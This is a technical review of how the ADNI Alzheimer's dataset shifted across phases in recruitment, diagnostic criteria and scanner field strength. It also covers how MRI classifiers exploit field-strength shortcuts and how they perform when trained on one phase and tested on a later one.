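ADNI's participants have changed as well as its scanners. Each phase recruited to a target for each diagnosis, so the shares of CN, MCI and AD in the data reflect what the study's organisers wanted to learn. *Association of cancer history with Alzheimer's disease onset and structural brain changes* points out that ADNI is not a population study. If the share of people with AD falls from one phase to the next, a classifier trained on the earlier mix faces a prevalence shift, even if dementia has not become rarer in the population.

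### Recruitment by phase

Aisen and colleagues give the diagnoses of new participants when they joined. The percentages leave out nine people in ADNI3 whose diagnosis is missing.

| Phase | New participants | CN | MCI | AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI1 | 819 | 229 (28%) | 402 (49%) | 188 (23%) |
| ADNI-GO | 131 | 0 | 131 (100%) | 0 |
| ADNI2 | 790 | 294 (37%) | 345 (44%) | 151 (19%) |
| ADNI3 | 692 | 374 (55%) | 237 (35%) | 72 (11%) |

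The best-documented change in ADNI's composition is in its mix of diagnoses. Between ADNI1 and ADNI3, the share of participants who were cognitively normal (CN) roughly doubled, and the share with Alzheimer's disease (AD) fell by more than half.

ADNI1 was designed to compare people with relatively "pure" Alzheimer's disease to healthy controls, so its entry rules excluded people with other conditions that affect cognition. *Overview of Alzheimer’s Disease Neuroimaging Initiative and future clinical trials* (Weiner, Kanoria and colleagues, 2024) explains that this reduced the variation in the measurements but also excluded a large part of the elderly population.

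ADNI-GO recruited only people with early MCI. Aisen and colleagues give their number as 200 in the text but 131 in a table, and Weiner and colleagues also give 131. ADNI2 then divided its recruits into five groups. Of its 294 CN participants, 106 had normal test scores but a memory complaint that would have kept them out of ADNI1. Just over half of its MCI participants had early MCI. These finer criteria proved hard to apply, and ADNI3 went back to three groups. As a result, the MCI label covers only more impaired people in ADNI1 but also includes milder cases in ADNI3.

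Age, sex and ethnicity changed too. The following figures come from *Alzheimer's clinical research data via R packages*, which describes software for working with ADNI's data. The figures include 596 people who have joined in ADNI4.

| Phase | Mean age at entry | Women | Black | White | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI1 | 75.2 | 42% | 5% | 93% | 2% |
| ADNI-GO | 71.6 | 46% | 3% | 90% | 6% |
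| ADNI2 | 72.7 | 48% | 4% | 92% | 4% |
| ADNI3 | 70.7 | 55% | 15% | 77% | 8% |
| ADNI4 | 69.1 | 62% | 35% | 50% | 13% |

The age difference alone could affect a classifier. Healthy older adults lose about 1% of their hippocampal volume a year. If ADNI4's healthy recruits are six years younger than ADNI1's, their hippocampi should be about 6% larger, which is more than any of the average scanner effects in the previous section. The growing share of women has the opposite effect on a classifier that uses raw volumes, because women's brains are smaller on average.

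Most of the change in ethnicity was deliberate. Late in ADNI3, after the COVID-19 pandemic had sharply cut enrolment, 13 sites tried new ways of reaching under-represented groups, including work with community organisations and advertising on social media. *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative‐4 (ADNI‐4) Engagement Core* (Rivera Mindt, Arentoft and colleagues, 2024) reports that 94% of the people who joined at those sites during the trial period came from such groups. ADNI4 then set a goal that at least half of all new participants be from ethnic minorities, have 12 years of education or less, or live in rural areas. Of the first 35 to join, 21 qualified, none of them by living in a rural area.

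To reach this goal, ADNI4 relaxed the entry rules that had kept many of these people out. It accepts some small strokes and extensive white matter damage, provided they do not distort the anatomy. Damaged white matter is darker than healthy white matter on a T1 scan, so software can mistake it for grey matter. ADNI4 also accepts people with more symptoms of depression, raising the maximum score on a depression scale from 5 in ADNI1 to 9. The new scans will therefore show more kinds of brain disease than the old ones, and a classifier trained on ADNI1 has had little chance to learn which of them are unrelated to Alzheimer's.

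ADNI4 may also change the CN group by raising the share with amyloid, which the demographic figures would not show. A project description from the Mayo Clinic gives targets of 40% CN, 40% MCI and 20% dementia for about 500 new participants, with amyloid present in 80% of the whole group. Even if everyone with MCI or dementia had amyloid, half of the CN participants would also need to have it for the total to reach 80%. A little over a third of ADNI's earlier CN participants had it. These figures are only targets, so they don't document an actual shift. But the dementia target is nearly twice ADNI3's share, which suggests that the fall in the share of participants with AD since ADNI1 may partly reverse.

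### Ageing, dropout and death

Recruitment figures describe the people who join in a phase, but many of the scans come from people who joined earlier. ADNI planned to include 550 new participants in ADNI2 and about 700 continuing from ADNI1 and ADNI-GO. In 2012, new recruits averaged about 73 years old, while the remaining ADNI1 volunteers would have averaged about 81 if those who stayed were typical in age. The scans from that year therefore come from two groups about eight years apart in average age, and it is difficult to separate the effect of participants' ageing from that of the calendar year.

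Aisen and colleagues put the dropout rate at 5 to 10% a year, which would leave 35 to 60% of a group after ten years. Dropout can also change the mix of diagnoses, because people with dementia die sooner and find long visits harder. ADNI1 had 229 CN and 188 AD participants. If it lost 5% of the remaining CN participants and 20% of the remaining AD participants each year, about 177 and 62 would be left after five years, and the AD share of these two groups would have fallen from 45% to 26% with no change in recruitment.

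Those rates are invented, and the overall dropout rate does not show how much dropout differs between groups. In *Disease progression in probable limbic‐predominant age‐related TDP‐43 encephalopathy*, a study of 108 ADNI participants, the AD group had spent an average of 3.1 years in ADNI and the CN group about 4.5. This hints that AD participants drop out sooner, though some of the gap may come from when people joined. Dropout probably also changes who remains in the CN group. Someone who has come back for ten years and is still cognitively normal at 85 is likely to be unusually healthy for that age.

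Participants with MCI join the AD group when they develop dementia. At the rate of 16% a year seen in ADNI1, about 64 of its 402 MCI participants would have done so in the first year. Because their dementia is recent, they may be less impaired than participants who already had dementia when they enrolled.

According to *Enhancing Alzheimer Disease Detection Using Neuropsychiatric Symptoms*, an ADNI committee reviews participants' reports and agrees on a diagnosis. Developers have to choose whether to label a scan with the person's diagnosis at entry or at the time of the scan. If a man joined with MCI in 2006 and had dementia by 2012, a developer using entry labels would still count his 2012 scan as MCI. With many such people, the "MCI" scans would show more atrophy each year even if nothing else changed.

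The share of scans also differs from the share of people because ADNI1 scheduled more visits for some groups. *Evaluating trajectories of episodic memory in normal cognition and mild cognitive impairment* reports that participants with MCI had visits every six months for three years, while CN participants had visits every six months for one year and then annually. Over three years, that makes seven visits for each MCI participant and five for each CN participant, including the first. With one scan per visit and no dropout, an ADNI1 dataset would have 1.8 times as many MCI as CN participants but 2.5 times as many MCI as CN scans.

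### AD scans by year in one subset

Shah and colleagues give the counts by year for 3,880 T1 scans of 573 ADNI participants, made from 2006 to 2017, on which they trained a classifier one period at a time. They label the columns of their table 2010 to 2014, but the first includes everything up to 2010 and the last everything from 2014 onwards. Adding their figures for men and women gives:

| Scan year | CN | MCI | AD | Total | AD share |
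|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2010 | 152 | 199 | 6 | 357 | 1.7% |
| 2011 | 460 | 229 | 78 | 767 | 10.2% |
| 2012 | 812 | 246 | 324 | 1,382 | 23.4% |
| 2013 | 429 | 136 | 220 | 785 | 28.0% |
| From 2014 | 403 | 150 | 36 | 589 | 6.1% |

The AD share in the subset rises from under 2% to 28% and then drops to 6%, but this large shift does not reflect who was recruited into ADNI. For *Baseline MRI Predictors of Conversion from MCI to Probable AD in the ADNI Cohort*, Risacher, Saykin and colleagues (2009) downloaded the first scans of ADNI1's participants, taken between August 2005 and October 2007. Of these participants, 188 had AD. They alone should have produced several hundred AD scans by 2010, especially since each exam included two T1 scans, yet the subset has six AD scans.

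The selection must have removed nearly all of ADNI1's AD patients, and Shah and colleagues give no rule that would explain this. Keeping only people with many years of follow-up could have had this effect, for example, because people with dementia tend to leave early. ADNI1 had the highest share of people with AD of the first four phases, but a reader of the table could conclude that dementia was rare in early ADNI.

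The subset's AD and CN groups also differ in sex ratio. In 2012, men account for 66% of the AD scans and half of the CN scans. In 2013, they account for 57% of the AD scans. A classifier could therefore gain some accuracy on the 2012 scans by recognising male brains, but would gain less on the 2013 scans.

The 3,880 scans are not independent examples, because each person contributed almost seven on average. The 36 AD scans from 2014 onwards may come from far fewer than 36 people. A classifier that misclassifies one scan may misclassify all of that person's scans, so any estimate of sensitivity for this period is very uncertain.

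### What a positive result means at different prevalences

Suppose a classifier only has to decide whether a scan shows AD or not. It detects 85% of AD scans (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 85% of the others (its specificity). If π is the share of scans that are AD, the probability that a positive result is right is:

PPV = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

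The positive predictive value (PPV) is the probability that a positive result is right. In the 2013 column, the share of scans that are AD (π) is 28%. The classifier detects 187 of the 220 AD scans and wrongly flags about 85 of the other 565, so its PPV is 187/272, or 69%. From 2014 onwards, π is 6.1%. The classifier detects about 31 of 36 AD scans and wrongly flags about 83 of the other 553, so its PPV is only 27%.

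The classifier is correct on 85% of AD scans and 85% of the rest in both periods, so its overall accuracy stays at 85% and someone monitoring accuracy alone would notice nothing. Negative results become more reliable, rising from 94% correct to 99%. Positive results become less reliable: they were correct about two times in three in 2013, but less often a year later.

In practice, specificity is unlikely to stay fixed, because the non-AD scans are a mixture of CN and MCI, and MCI scans are easier to mistake for AD. For example, a classifier might correctly label 95% of CN scans but only 65% of MCI scans as non-AD. Up to 2010, MCI accounts for 57% of the subset's non-AD scans, so the classifier's overall specificity would be 78%. From 2014, MCI accounts for 27%, and specificity would be 87%. Replacing late MCI with early MCI could raise it further, since milder cases look more like healthy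 brains. The standard prevalence calculation misses both effects because it is based on the assumption that the people within each group stay the same.

### The boundaries of CN, MCI and dementia

ADNI has used the same memory test since ADNI1, but its diagnostic cutoffs have changed. The table below compares the ADNI1 and ADNI4 rules for people with 8 to 15 years of education. The first two rows cover recall of a short story, scored out of 25, and the last covers the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a general cognitive test scored out of 30.

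| Rule | ADNI1 | ADNI4 |
|---|---|---|
| Story recall for CN | 5 or more | 5 or more |
| Story recall for MCI | 4 or less | 9 or less |
| Memory complaint in CN | Not allowed | Allowed |
| MMSE for dementia | 20 to 26 | 20 to 28 |

In ADNI1, the memory score separated CN from MCI. A woman with 12 years of education who recalled seven items could enter only as CN, and only if she reported no memory problem. In ADNI4, she could belong to either group, depending on whether she reports a memory problem and how a clinician rates her memory in daily life. Two women with the same score and MRI scan can now have different labels because one of them worries about her memory, which the scan does not show.

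This is the clearest concept shift documented in ADNI's own rules, but its effect on a classifier may be modest. Aisen and colleagues report average scores of 1.3 for people with early MCI, 1.6 for late MCI and 4.4 for dementia on a clinical rating of memory and daily functioning. The rating runs from 0 to 18, and higher scores mean worse impairment. Early and late MCI are so close on this scale that adding the milder group moves the average only slightly. The wider MMSE range for dementia could matter more if ADNI4 recruits many people near the top of that range, because the AD group would then include milder cases than ADNI1 accepted.

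A small change in the rule for dementia could relabel many similar scans. Risacher and colleagues compared ADNI1 participants who had AD with 62 who had MCI at entry but received a dementia diagnosis within a year. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no significant difference in grey matter density anywhere in the brain. The brains of the 62 already resembled those of people with AD, so a slightly looser definition of dementia could have put them in the AD group from the start. A classifier that labelled their first scans AD would be counted as wrong under ADNI1's rules, even though its label would match the diagnosis they received within a year.

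In March 2026, ADNI also announced that it had removed all data from 78 participants because of serious concerns about their cognitive and functional assessments (ADNI, 2026). It asked researchers to stop using these data and to revise any papers that had relied on them. A developer who downloaded ADNI before the removal may have trained a classifier on diagnoses that ADNI no longer trusts, and would get a different sample from a new download.

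### Clinical and biological definitions of Alzheimer's disease

The definition of Alzheimer's disease has changed more outside ADNI than within it. For most of the twentieth century, doctors diagnosed the disease from symptoms and could confirm it only by examining the brain after death. Since 2011, successive expert groups have given more weight to biomarkers, measurable signs of the disease such as amyloid on a PET scan.

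| Criteria | What counts as Alzheimer's disease | Use in ADNI's diagnostic groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | "Probable" disease: dementia with a typical course and no other apparent cause | Dementia group in ADNI1 |
| 2011 | Dementia diagnosed mainly from symptoms, with biomarkers as supporting evidence; also MCI due to Alzheimer's and, for research, a stage before symptoms | Dementia group in ADNI4 |
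| 2018 | Biomarker evidence of both amyloid and tau, whatever the symptoms; for research only | None |
| 2024 | An abnormal result on an accepted core biomarker, such as amyloid PET, whatever the symptoms; also meant to guide clinical care | None |

Under the 2018 and 2024 criteria, people can have Alzheimer's disease without symptoms, and a person with dementia may not have it. Other researchers argue that many older people with amyloid never develop dementia, so doctors should describe those without symptoms as at risk instead of telling them they have a disease.

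ADNI's labels have always been clinical. ADNI1 had no biomarker requirement for any group. Rivera Mindt and colleagues list the 2011 guidelines as ADNI4's standard for dementia, and the entry rules for its three groups still rely on memory tests, complaints and clinical ratings. According to ADNI's *Study Cohort Information*, screening also aims to exclude people whose dementia probably has another cause, such as Parkinson's disease. ADNI4 uses blood tests to help decide whom to invite, which affects who is in the data but not which label they receive. The move to a biological definition of Alzheimer's has therefore not caused a concept shift in ADNI's released diagnoses.

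It can still cause one when researchers make their own labels. ADNI shares its amyloid results, and a developer might train on clinical diagnoses and later test on biological ones. *APOE ɛ4 carriership determines a faster plasma p‐tau217 progression in Aβ‐positive individuals*, a study of a genetic risk factor, gives counts from which one can work out how much would change:

| Clinical label | People | With amyloid | Without amyloid |
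|---|---|---|---|
| CN | 614 | 208 (34%) | 406 (66%) |
| MCI | 646 | 363 (56%) | 283 (44%) |
| AD | 240 | 209 (87%) | 31 (13%) |

If amyloid alone defined the disease, roughly as in the 2024 criteria, 780 of these 1,500 people would have Alzheimer's instead of 240. More than a quarter of the 780 would be cognitively normal. Many of those cognitively normal people probably have little atrophy, so a classifier that relies on hippocampal shrinkage would miss them. Redefining the disease this way would be a much larger change than moving the boundary of MCI by half a standard deviation.

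The 13% of AD participants without amyloid is about half the share that Aisen and colleagues give. The simplest explanation is that the two figures cover different participants, since theirs comes from ADNI's early amyloid scans. But ADNI's clinicians may also have become better at recognising other causes of dementia, or some of them may have known the amyloid results. According to ADNI, all ADNI4 participants can choose to learn their own result. Participants who learn that they have amyloid might report more memory problems, and clinicians who know it might diagnose dementia more readily. These effects are only possibilities, but they would make an officially clinical diagnosis depend partly on a biomarker.

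Other diseases can also shrink the hippocampus. The study of 108 participants mentioned above included 32 who probably had limbic-predominant age-related TDP-43 encephalopathy (LATE), in which a different protein builds up in the brain. None had detectable amyloid or tau on PET. ADNI had diagnosed 24 of them with MCI and five with dementia, and had classed three as CN. Relative to head size, their hippocampi were even smaller (0.22) than those of the AD group (0.28), while healthy participants measured 0.36. Researchers use hippocampal atrophy as one of the signs of LATE in living people, so the group would have small hippocampi almost by definition. The 32 were also selected, so they cannot be used to estimate how common LATE is in ADNI. But a classifier would probably assign many of them to AD, which would be correct for at most the five with dementia under ADNI's clinical rules and for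 none of them under a biological definition.

LATE becomes more common with age. As rollover participants grow older, it may account for more of the atrophy seen in ADNI, and a small hippocampus would then be weaker evidence of amyloid than it was in the first years of the study. It is unknown whether this has already happened in ADNI's later scans.

### Anti-amyloid drugs

Classifiers can use atrophy because it usually accompanies a decline in memory and thinking. Drugs that clear amyloid slow cognitive decline, by up to 30 to 40% according to Weiner and colleagues, but speed up the loss of brain volume. The reason is still uncertain. One proposal is that part of the lost volume is the plaques themselves and the inflammation around them, in which case the faster loss would not mean that more nerve cells had died.

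In a hypothetical example, two people start with the same brain volume and the same mild impairment, but only one is treated. Over a year, the untreated person loses 20 ml and worsens by 2.0 points on a clinical scale, while the treated person loses 25 ml and worsens by 1.4 points. A classifier trained on untreated people would rate the treated person as more advanced, although that person is less impaired. The link between volume and diagnosis would differ between treated and untreated people, and the scan alone would not show which link applied.

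This would change P(y | x), the probability of a diagnosis given the scan, even if clinicians kept the same diagnostic rules. The effect resembles concept shift, but the cause is a change in the patients' anatomy, P(z | y). Relabelling old scans would not fix it, because almost none of them come from treated patients. The first of these drugs, aducanumab, reached the US market in 2021, and the first full approval of a drug that slows the disease followed in 2023. A classifier therefore cannot learn what a treated brain looks like from ADNI1 and ADNI2 scans, except from those of any volunteers who had taken such drugs in trials.

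Anti-amyloid treatment would also complicate biological labels. An amyloid PET scan can turn negative after the drug has cleared most of the plaques. A developer who defined AD by the latest PET scan would then label the person as free of the disease, even though their T1 scan showed more atrophy than before.

Anti-amyloid treatment is so far only a possible source of shift in ADNI. Rivera Mindt and colleagues report that ADNI4 accepts people with MCI or dementia who take an approved anti-amyloid drug if their treatment has been stable for 24 weeks. This eligibility rule does not show how many treated people have joined or whether their scans mislead classifiers. The effect on ADNI as a whole will be small as long as few participants take the drugs. ADNI4 encourages its sites to complete a participant's first visit before treatment starts, which would provide an untreated scan of the same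 person for comparison.

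## When the scanner predicts the diagnosis

ADNI changed its scanners and the mix of people it recruited over the same years. ADNI1 scanned mostly at 1.5T and enrolled many people with dementia or fairly advanced MCI. Later phases scanned new volunteers at 3T and enrolled more healthy people and milder MCI cases. In data pooled across phases, a 1.5T scan is therefore more likely than a 3T scan to come from someone who has dementia or will soon develop it. Field strength correlates with diagnosis because it indicates roughly when a person joined, and people who joined earlier tended to be more ill.

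A network that exploits the link between scanner and diagnosis has learned a shortcut. It can score well on people who weren't in its training data, as long as the test scans come from the same mixture of ADNI phases. Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture.

The case for expecting shortcuts to damage Alzheimer's classifiers has four premises:

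1. Scanner type and diagnosis are correlated in the training data.
2. The scanner leaves a trace in the image.
3. Training rewards a network for using any trace that predicts the label.
4. The correlation is different in later data.

The correlation and the trace are easy to document, but it is harder to show how much a particular network relies on them and how much that reliance worsens its performance on later scans.

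### A prediction rule that ignores the brain

*Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging* (Petersen, Feragen and colleagues, 2022) used one T1 scan from each of 1,497 people in ADNI1, ADNI2 and ADNI3. The study classed a person's MCI as progressive if a dementia diagnosis followed within five years of the scan, and as stable if none did and the person had at least one valid diagnosis in years three to five.

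| Group | 1.5T | 3T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive MCI | 184 | 70 | 254 |
| Stable MCI | 122 | 138 | 260 |

A rule that predicts progression for every 1.5T scan and stability for every 3T scan correctly identifies 184 of the 254 people who progressed (72.4%) and 138 of the 260 who did not (53.1%). Its balanced accuracy is 62.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

That score is respectable for this task. *Reproducible evaluation of classification methods in Alzheimer's disease* (2018) tested how well a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that adds up weighted brain measurements, could separate stable from progressive MCI in ADNI. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 60 to 62% on 1.5T scans and 66 to 71% on 3T scans. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but the scanner's field strength alone predicted the diagnosis about as well as that classifier did from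 1.5T scans.

The correlation most likely comes from the early MCI group that ADNI began to recruit at 3T in 2010. Petersen and colleagues' labeling may understate the correlation. A recent volunteer who develops dementia after a year immediately counts as progressive, but one who does not needs at least three years of follow-up to count as stable. This raises the share of progressors among recent scans, most of which are 3T.

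The same rule works for separating AD from CN. If a is the share of the ill group scanned at 1.5T and b is the share of the comparison group, its balanced accuracy is:

(1 + a − b) / 2

Two other ADNI samples allow the same calculation. One is from Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *PANDA*, who developed a way to train MRI classifiers with help from other kinds of data. The other is from *Machine learning and interpretability methods to investigate Alzheimer's disease* (2024), a conference presentation on explaining what classifiers do. Petersen and colleagues print a 3T count of 547 for the healthy controls, which does not fit their row total of 648. The calculation uses 429 instead, the count implied by the total and the printed percentage.

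| Sample | Comparison | Share at 1.5T | Balanced accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petersen and colleagues | Progressive and stable MCI | 72.4% and 46.9% | 62.8% |
| Petersen and colleagues | AD and CN | 52.2% and 33.8% | 59.2% |
| Bhat and colleagues | AD and CN | 40.1% and 21.3% | 59.4% |
| *Machine learning and interpretability methods* | AD and CN | 57% and 44% | 56.5% |

The pattern holds across these different ways of selecting people from ADNI, but its strength depends on the selection. The samples probably share many participants, so they do not confirm the pattern independently.

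### Scanner traces in the image

Differences in noise and contrast between 1.5T and 3T scans can reveal which scanner was used, and rescaling the brightness of each scan does not remove them. Two scans can have the same average and spread of brightness but still differ in sharpness, noise and the contrast between grey and white matter. *Image encoded biological and non biological variables may be used as shortcuts* concludes that brain scans contain site-specific information that simple intensity harmonisation cannot remove.

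Networks trained to detect disease also retain information about the scanner. One network, trained on 1,880 scans from 41 centres, recognised Parkinson's disease with 74% accuracy. Its internal features were also enough to classify the scanner type with 79% accuracy, although the network was never given this label. This alone does not prove that the network used the scanner type in its diagnoses, because the final layer could in principle ignore it.

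### What training rewards

Networks are usually trained to minimise cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. A network with no information about the people in Petersen and colleagues' two MCI groups could do no better than give each label a probability of about 50%, for a loss of 0.693. If it could detect only field strength, it would put the chance of progression at 60% for 1.5T scans and 34% for 3T scans, and the loss would fall to 0.659. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whether the reduction comes from field strength or from the hippocampus.

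Detecting the scanner's field strength helps a network less once it can also measure atrophy. If people scanned at 1.5T progressed more often only because their hippocampi were already smaller, a network that measured hippocampal volume perfectly would gain nothing from detecting field strength. But no network measures it perfectly, and field strength also correlates with things that a T1 scan shows poorly, such as how strictly ADNI defined MCI when a person joined. Detecting field strength therefore probably still helps somewhat.

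In the case study *MRI Field Strength Predicts Alzheimer's Disease*, Thibeau-Sutre, Couvy-Duchesne and colleagues (2022) used ADNI to show that ignoring field strength can bias the performance of a deep learning model that predicts progression from MRI scans. They wrote it partly as a warning, because they think deep learning researchers are not always aware of such biases, and they discuss ways to overcome them.

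The most direct option is to break the correlation before training, by using a single field strength or by matching the groups on it. Matching can discard much of the data. A developer using Petersen and colleagues' MCI sample would have to drop 62 progressive cases at 1.5T and 68 stable cases at 3T, a quarter of the 514 people, to get equal numbers of progressive and stable cases at each field strength.

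Bhat and colleagues report more detailed numbers for classifying AD against CN. They trained networks on 844 people from several ADNI phases and tested them on another 177. Their basic network started from weights learned on other medical scans, and they kept its early layers fixed. They also trained a different network in which every layer could change. In a third version, they used cognitive test scores during training to shape how the basic network represented each diagnosis, but gave it only the MRI scan at test time. A false positive here is a healthy control whom the network labels as having AD.

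| Network | False positives at 1.5T | False positives at 3T | AUC at 1.5T | AUC at 3T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, early layers fixed | 52.2% | 14.1% | 0.695 | 0.814 |
| All layers trainable | 33.3% | 8.7% | 0.800 | 0.911 |
| Basic, with cognitive scores in training | 27.9% | 13.8% | 0.703 | 0.804 |

The basic network classified 52.2% of the healthy people scanned at 1.5T as ill. Bhat and colleagues argue that the imbalance in their training data "permits a field-strength shortcut". The test set had only 37 controls at 1.5T, so that rate amounts to about 19 people, averaged over three training runs. A gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

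A shortcut can explain only part of the results in the table. If the network only added a fixed amount to the AD score of every 1.5T scan, more controls would cross the cut-off, but the order of the 1.5T scores, and therefore their AUC, would not change. The AUC was lower at 1.5T, so the network also ranked those scans less accurately. Noise may be one reason, and another may be that ADNI1's controls were older than later controls and so had more age-related atrophy.

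The version trained with cognitive scores provides the best evidence that the model also used a shortcut. Its false positives at 1.5T fell by almost half, while its false positives at 3T and both AUCs barely changed, as we would expect if the extra training had mostly removed an unwarranted increase in the model's scores for 1.5T scans. Sensitivity at each field strength would have helped test this, because a shortcut should raise sensitivity at 1.5T and noise should lower it, but the comparison includes only false positives and AUC.

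A classifier with fewer inputs can learn fewer shortcuts. Petersen and colleagues compared a convolutional network with 337,000 weights to a logistic regression that used only age, head size and the volumes of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex. They trained both on AD and CN scans and varied the share of women in the training set from none to all. The regression did about equally well at every proportion, and it beat the network on average. The network's accuracy on the MCI groups improved for both sexes as the share of women rose.

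Petersen and colleagues suggest that women with AD may be more informative training examples because the disease affects the sexes differently. Scanner differences could also have contributed, though this is a guess. ADNI enrolled relatively more women in its later phases, so a training set with more women probably also contained more 3T scans. Changing one characteristic of an ADNI sample can easily change the mix of scanners too.

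### When every scan is 3T

The correlation between field strength and diagnosis cannot hold in ADNI4, because all ADNI4 scans come from 3T scanners, according to ADNI's *Tabular MR data*. The rule described above would therefore predict that nobody in ADNI4 progresses, and its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

A real network would combine the scanner trace with evidence from the brain. In Petersen and colleagues' sample, a 1.5T scan is 1.54 times as common among progressors as among stable people, while a 3T scan is 0.52 times as common. If a man's brain and other characteristics suggest an even chance of progression, a network that treats field strength as independent evidence will put his chance at 61% with a 1.5T scan and 34% with a 3T scan. In an all-3T phase, it would give everyone like him the lower figure, even though field strength would no longer help predict who progresses.

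AUC within the new phase would stay the same while sensitivity fell, so a study that reported only AUC would miss the damage.

The lower scores may be correct, depending on who is in the later data. If a later phase enrols as large a share of mild cases as the 3T part of the training set did, progression is less common there too, and the shortcut acts as a crude adjustment for prevalence. The shortcut becomes harmful when people at higher risk are scanned at 3T. That could happen if ADNI4 meets its target of 20% of participants with dementia, or if a memory clinic with modern equipment adopts the classifier.

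Pooling phases also creates this shortcut. A classifier trained only on ADNI1's 1.5T scans gets no training on 3T images, but it cannot learn to use field strength, which never varies. Adding later phases supplies 3T images and, unless the developer balances the groups, also associates 3T with better health. Using 3T scans throughout removes only the field-strength shortcut. Manufacturer, head coil and software still vary between sites, and a classifier could use any of them instead if the sites differ in the patients they recruit.

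### Cues in standardised scans

A network can rely on unintended cues even when all the scans are very similar. *Clever Hans effect in a widely used Alzheimer's disease MRI dataset* (2025) used only 3T scans from ADNI2 with nearly identical voxel sizes. It trained the same network design on eight versions of these scans. Two were the full T1 image and the skull-stripped image, from which software had removed everything outside the brain. The other six were three binarised versions of each, in which every voxel was either black or white.

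Binarising an image removes the fine shading within grey and white matter and leaves mainly shapes. The networks' accuracy stayed similar without that shading, but should have dropped sharply if they had depended on it. Heatmaps, which mark the voxels that contribute most to a decision, showed that the networks used the outline of the brain, which skull stripping sharpens.

The outline partly reflects real atrophy, since a shrunken brain has wider grooves and larger fluid spaces that remain visible when the image is reduced to black and white. But it also depends on where the skull-stripping software cuts, and the software may make different mistakes on atrophied brains. Skull stripping solves some problems, such as the artificial faces in ADNI4, but makes the network depend more on the program that does the stripping. A network that relies on the outline may stay accurate when a new scanner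 changes tissue contrast but lose accuracy when the software is updated.

### Disease signals that look like shortcuts

Sun, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging both Lesion Features and Procedural Bias in Neuroimaging*, describe a processing error that helps predict AD. Software often warps each brain to fit a standard template. People with AD have enlarged fluid-filled ventricles, and after warping, the grey matter around the ventricles can wrongly appear enlarged too. Sun and colleagues call this "procedural bias". They built a classifier that uses it for prediction but keeps it separate from the voxels that show actual tissue loss. On ADNI, the classifier's results were comparable to or better than those of leading methods.

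The false enlargement does not reflect a real change in the grey matter, but it occurs because the disease has enlarged the ventricles. A change in recruitment would not break this link between the false enlargement and the disease in the way it breaks the link between field strength and diagnosis, although a different warping program might break it. Removing every feature that looks like an artefact could therefore discard some of the disease signal.

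Other evidence suggests that scanner differences matter little for ADNI classifiers. *Impact of image acquisition systems on Alzheimer's disease-related atrophy detection* corrected brain measurements for manufacturer and field strength and found that classification errors fell only slightly or not at all. It concludes that the effects of the disease outweigh those of the scanner. With one measurement program, MorphoBox, the correction slightly but significantly improved the separation of MCI from normal and AD from MCI, where anatomical differences are subtler.

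If correcting for the scanner leaves a classifier's error rate unchanged, the classifier may still have been using the scanner as a shortcut to the diagnosis. The correction removes unwanted variation, which should lower the error rate. But it can also remove the shortcut, which will raise the error rate if scanner and diagnosis are correlated in the test data as they were in the training data, so the two effects may cancel.

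Results within a single field strength avoid this difficulty, because field strength cannot distinguish people who were all scanned at the same one. In *Reproducible evaluation of classification methods in Alzheimer's disease*, balanced accuracy for AD against CN was still 84 to 88% within each strength, so most of the classifier's ability to separate the two groups came from something else, presumably atrophy. The classifier had much less information for predicting progression from MCI, so a shortcut could account for more of any apparent success on that task.

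A shortcut can also improve accuracy as long as the correlation lasts. If a hospital always sends its frailest patients to the scanner nearest the wards, a classifier that recognises that scanner will make fewer mistakes there. The benefit ends when the hospital changes its routine or replaces the machine.

Hospital archives offer many such cues. *Evaluation of MRI-based machine learning approaches for computer-aided diagnosis of dementia* (Bottani, Burgos and colleagues, 2023) tested classifiers on routine scans from 39 hospitals in the Paris area, taking the diagnoses from hospital records. Differences in image quality and in the use of contrast agent, which doctors inject to make some tissues stand out, raised balanced accuracy by more than 17 percentage points. When the researchers removed these differences, the classifiers performed very poorly. The classifiers did get more diagnoses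 right on that archive, but partly by detecting that doctors had decided to inject contrast agent.

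## How classifiers trained on earlier scans perform on later ones

Because ADNI's scanners, participants and labels have changed over time, a classifier trained on early scans is likely to do worse on later ones. In published studies that train on one period and test on another, results range from a small loss in performance to scores below chance, but some of the worst results have explanations other than a change in the scans.

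### Training on one phase and testing on another

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *An Explainable 3D Residual Self-Attention Deep Neural Network For Joint Atrophy Localization*, trained a convolutional network with self-attention to separate AD from CN. They used one scan per person, from 431 people in ADNI1 (1.5T), 258 in ADNI2 (3T) and 314 in ADNI3 (3T). The last column of the table shows the accuracy of labelling everyone CN, calculated from the study's group sizes.

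| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | AUC | Accuracy if all called CN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI1 | ADNI1 | 91.3% | 0.984 | 53.6% |
| ADNI1 | ADNI2 | 90.9% | 0.952 | 58.1% |
| ADNI1 | ADNI3 | 89.2% | 0.889 | 85.7% |
| ADNI2 | ADNI2 | 95.6% | 0.978 | 58.1% |
| ADNI2 | ADNI1 | 93.3% | 0.967 | 53.6% |
| ADNI2 | ADNI3 | 91.7% | 0.930 | 85.7% |

The accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' network fell by only two percentage points between ADNI1 and ADNI3, and they conclude that it generalises well. But only 45 of the 314 people from ADNI3 had AD, so labelling everyone CN would be 85.7% accurate there. AUC, which does not depend on the mix of diagnoses, fell much further. Within ADNI1, the network gave the CN scan the higher AD score in 1.6% of pairs of one AD and one CN scan, compared with 11.1% in ADNI3.

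The paper also reports a sensitivity of 78.8% and a specificity of 78.0% for the network trained on ADNI1 and tested on ADNI3. These figures cannot both be right if accuracy was 89.2%, because accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by group size, so it must lie between them. The sensitivity and specificity columns most likely contain recall and precision, each averaged over the AD and CN groups. Values calculated this way match the published figures for all four cross-phase tests to within 0.003.

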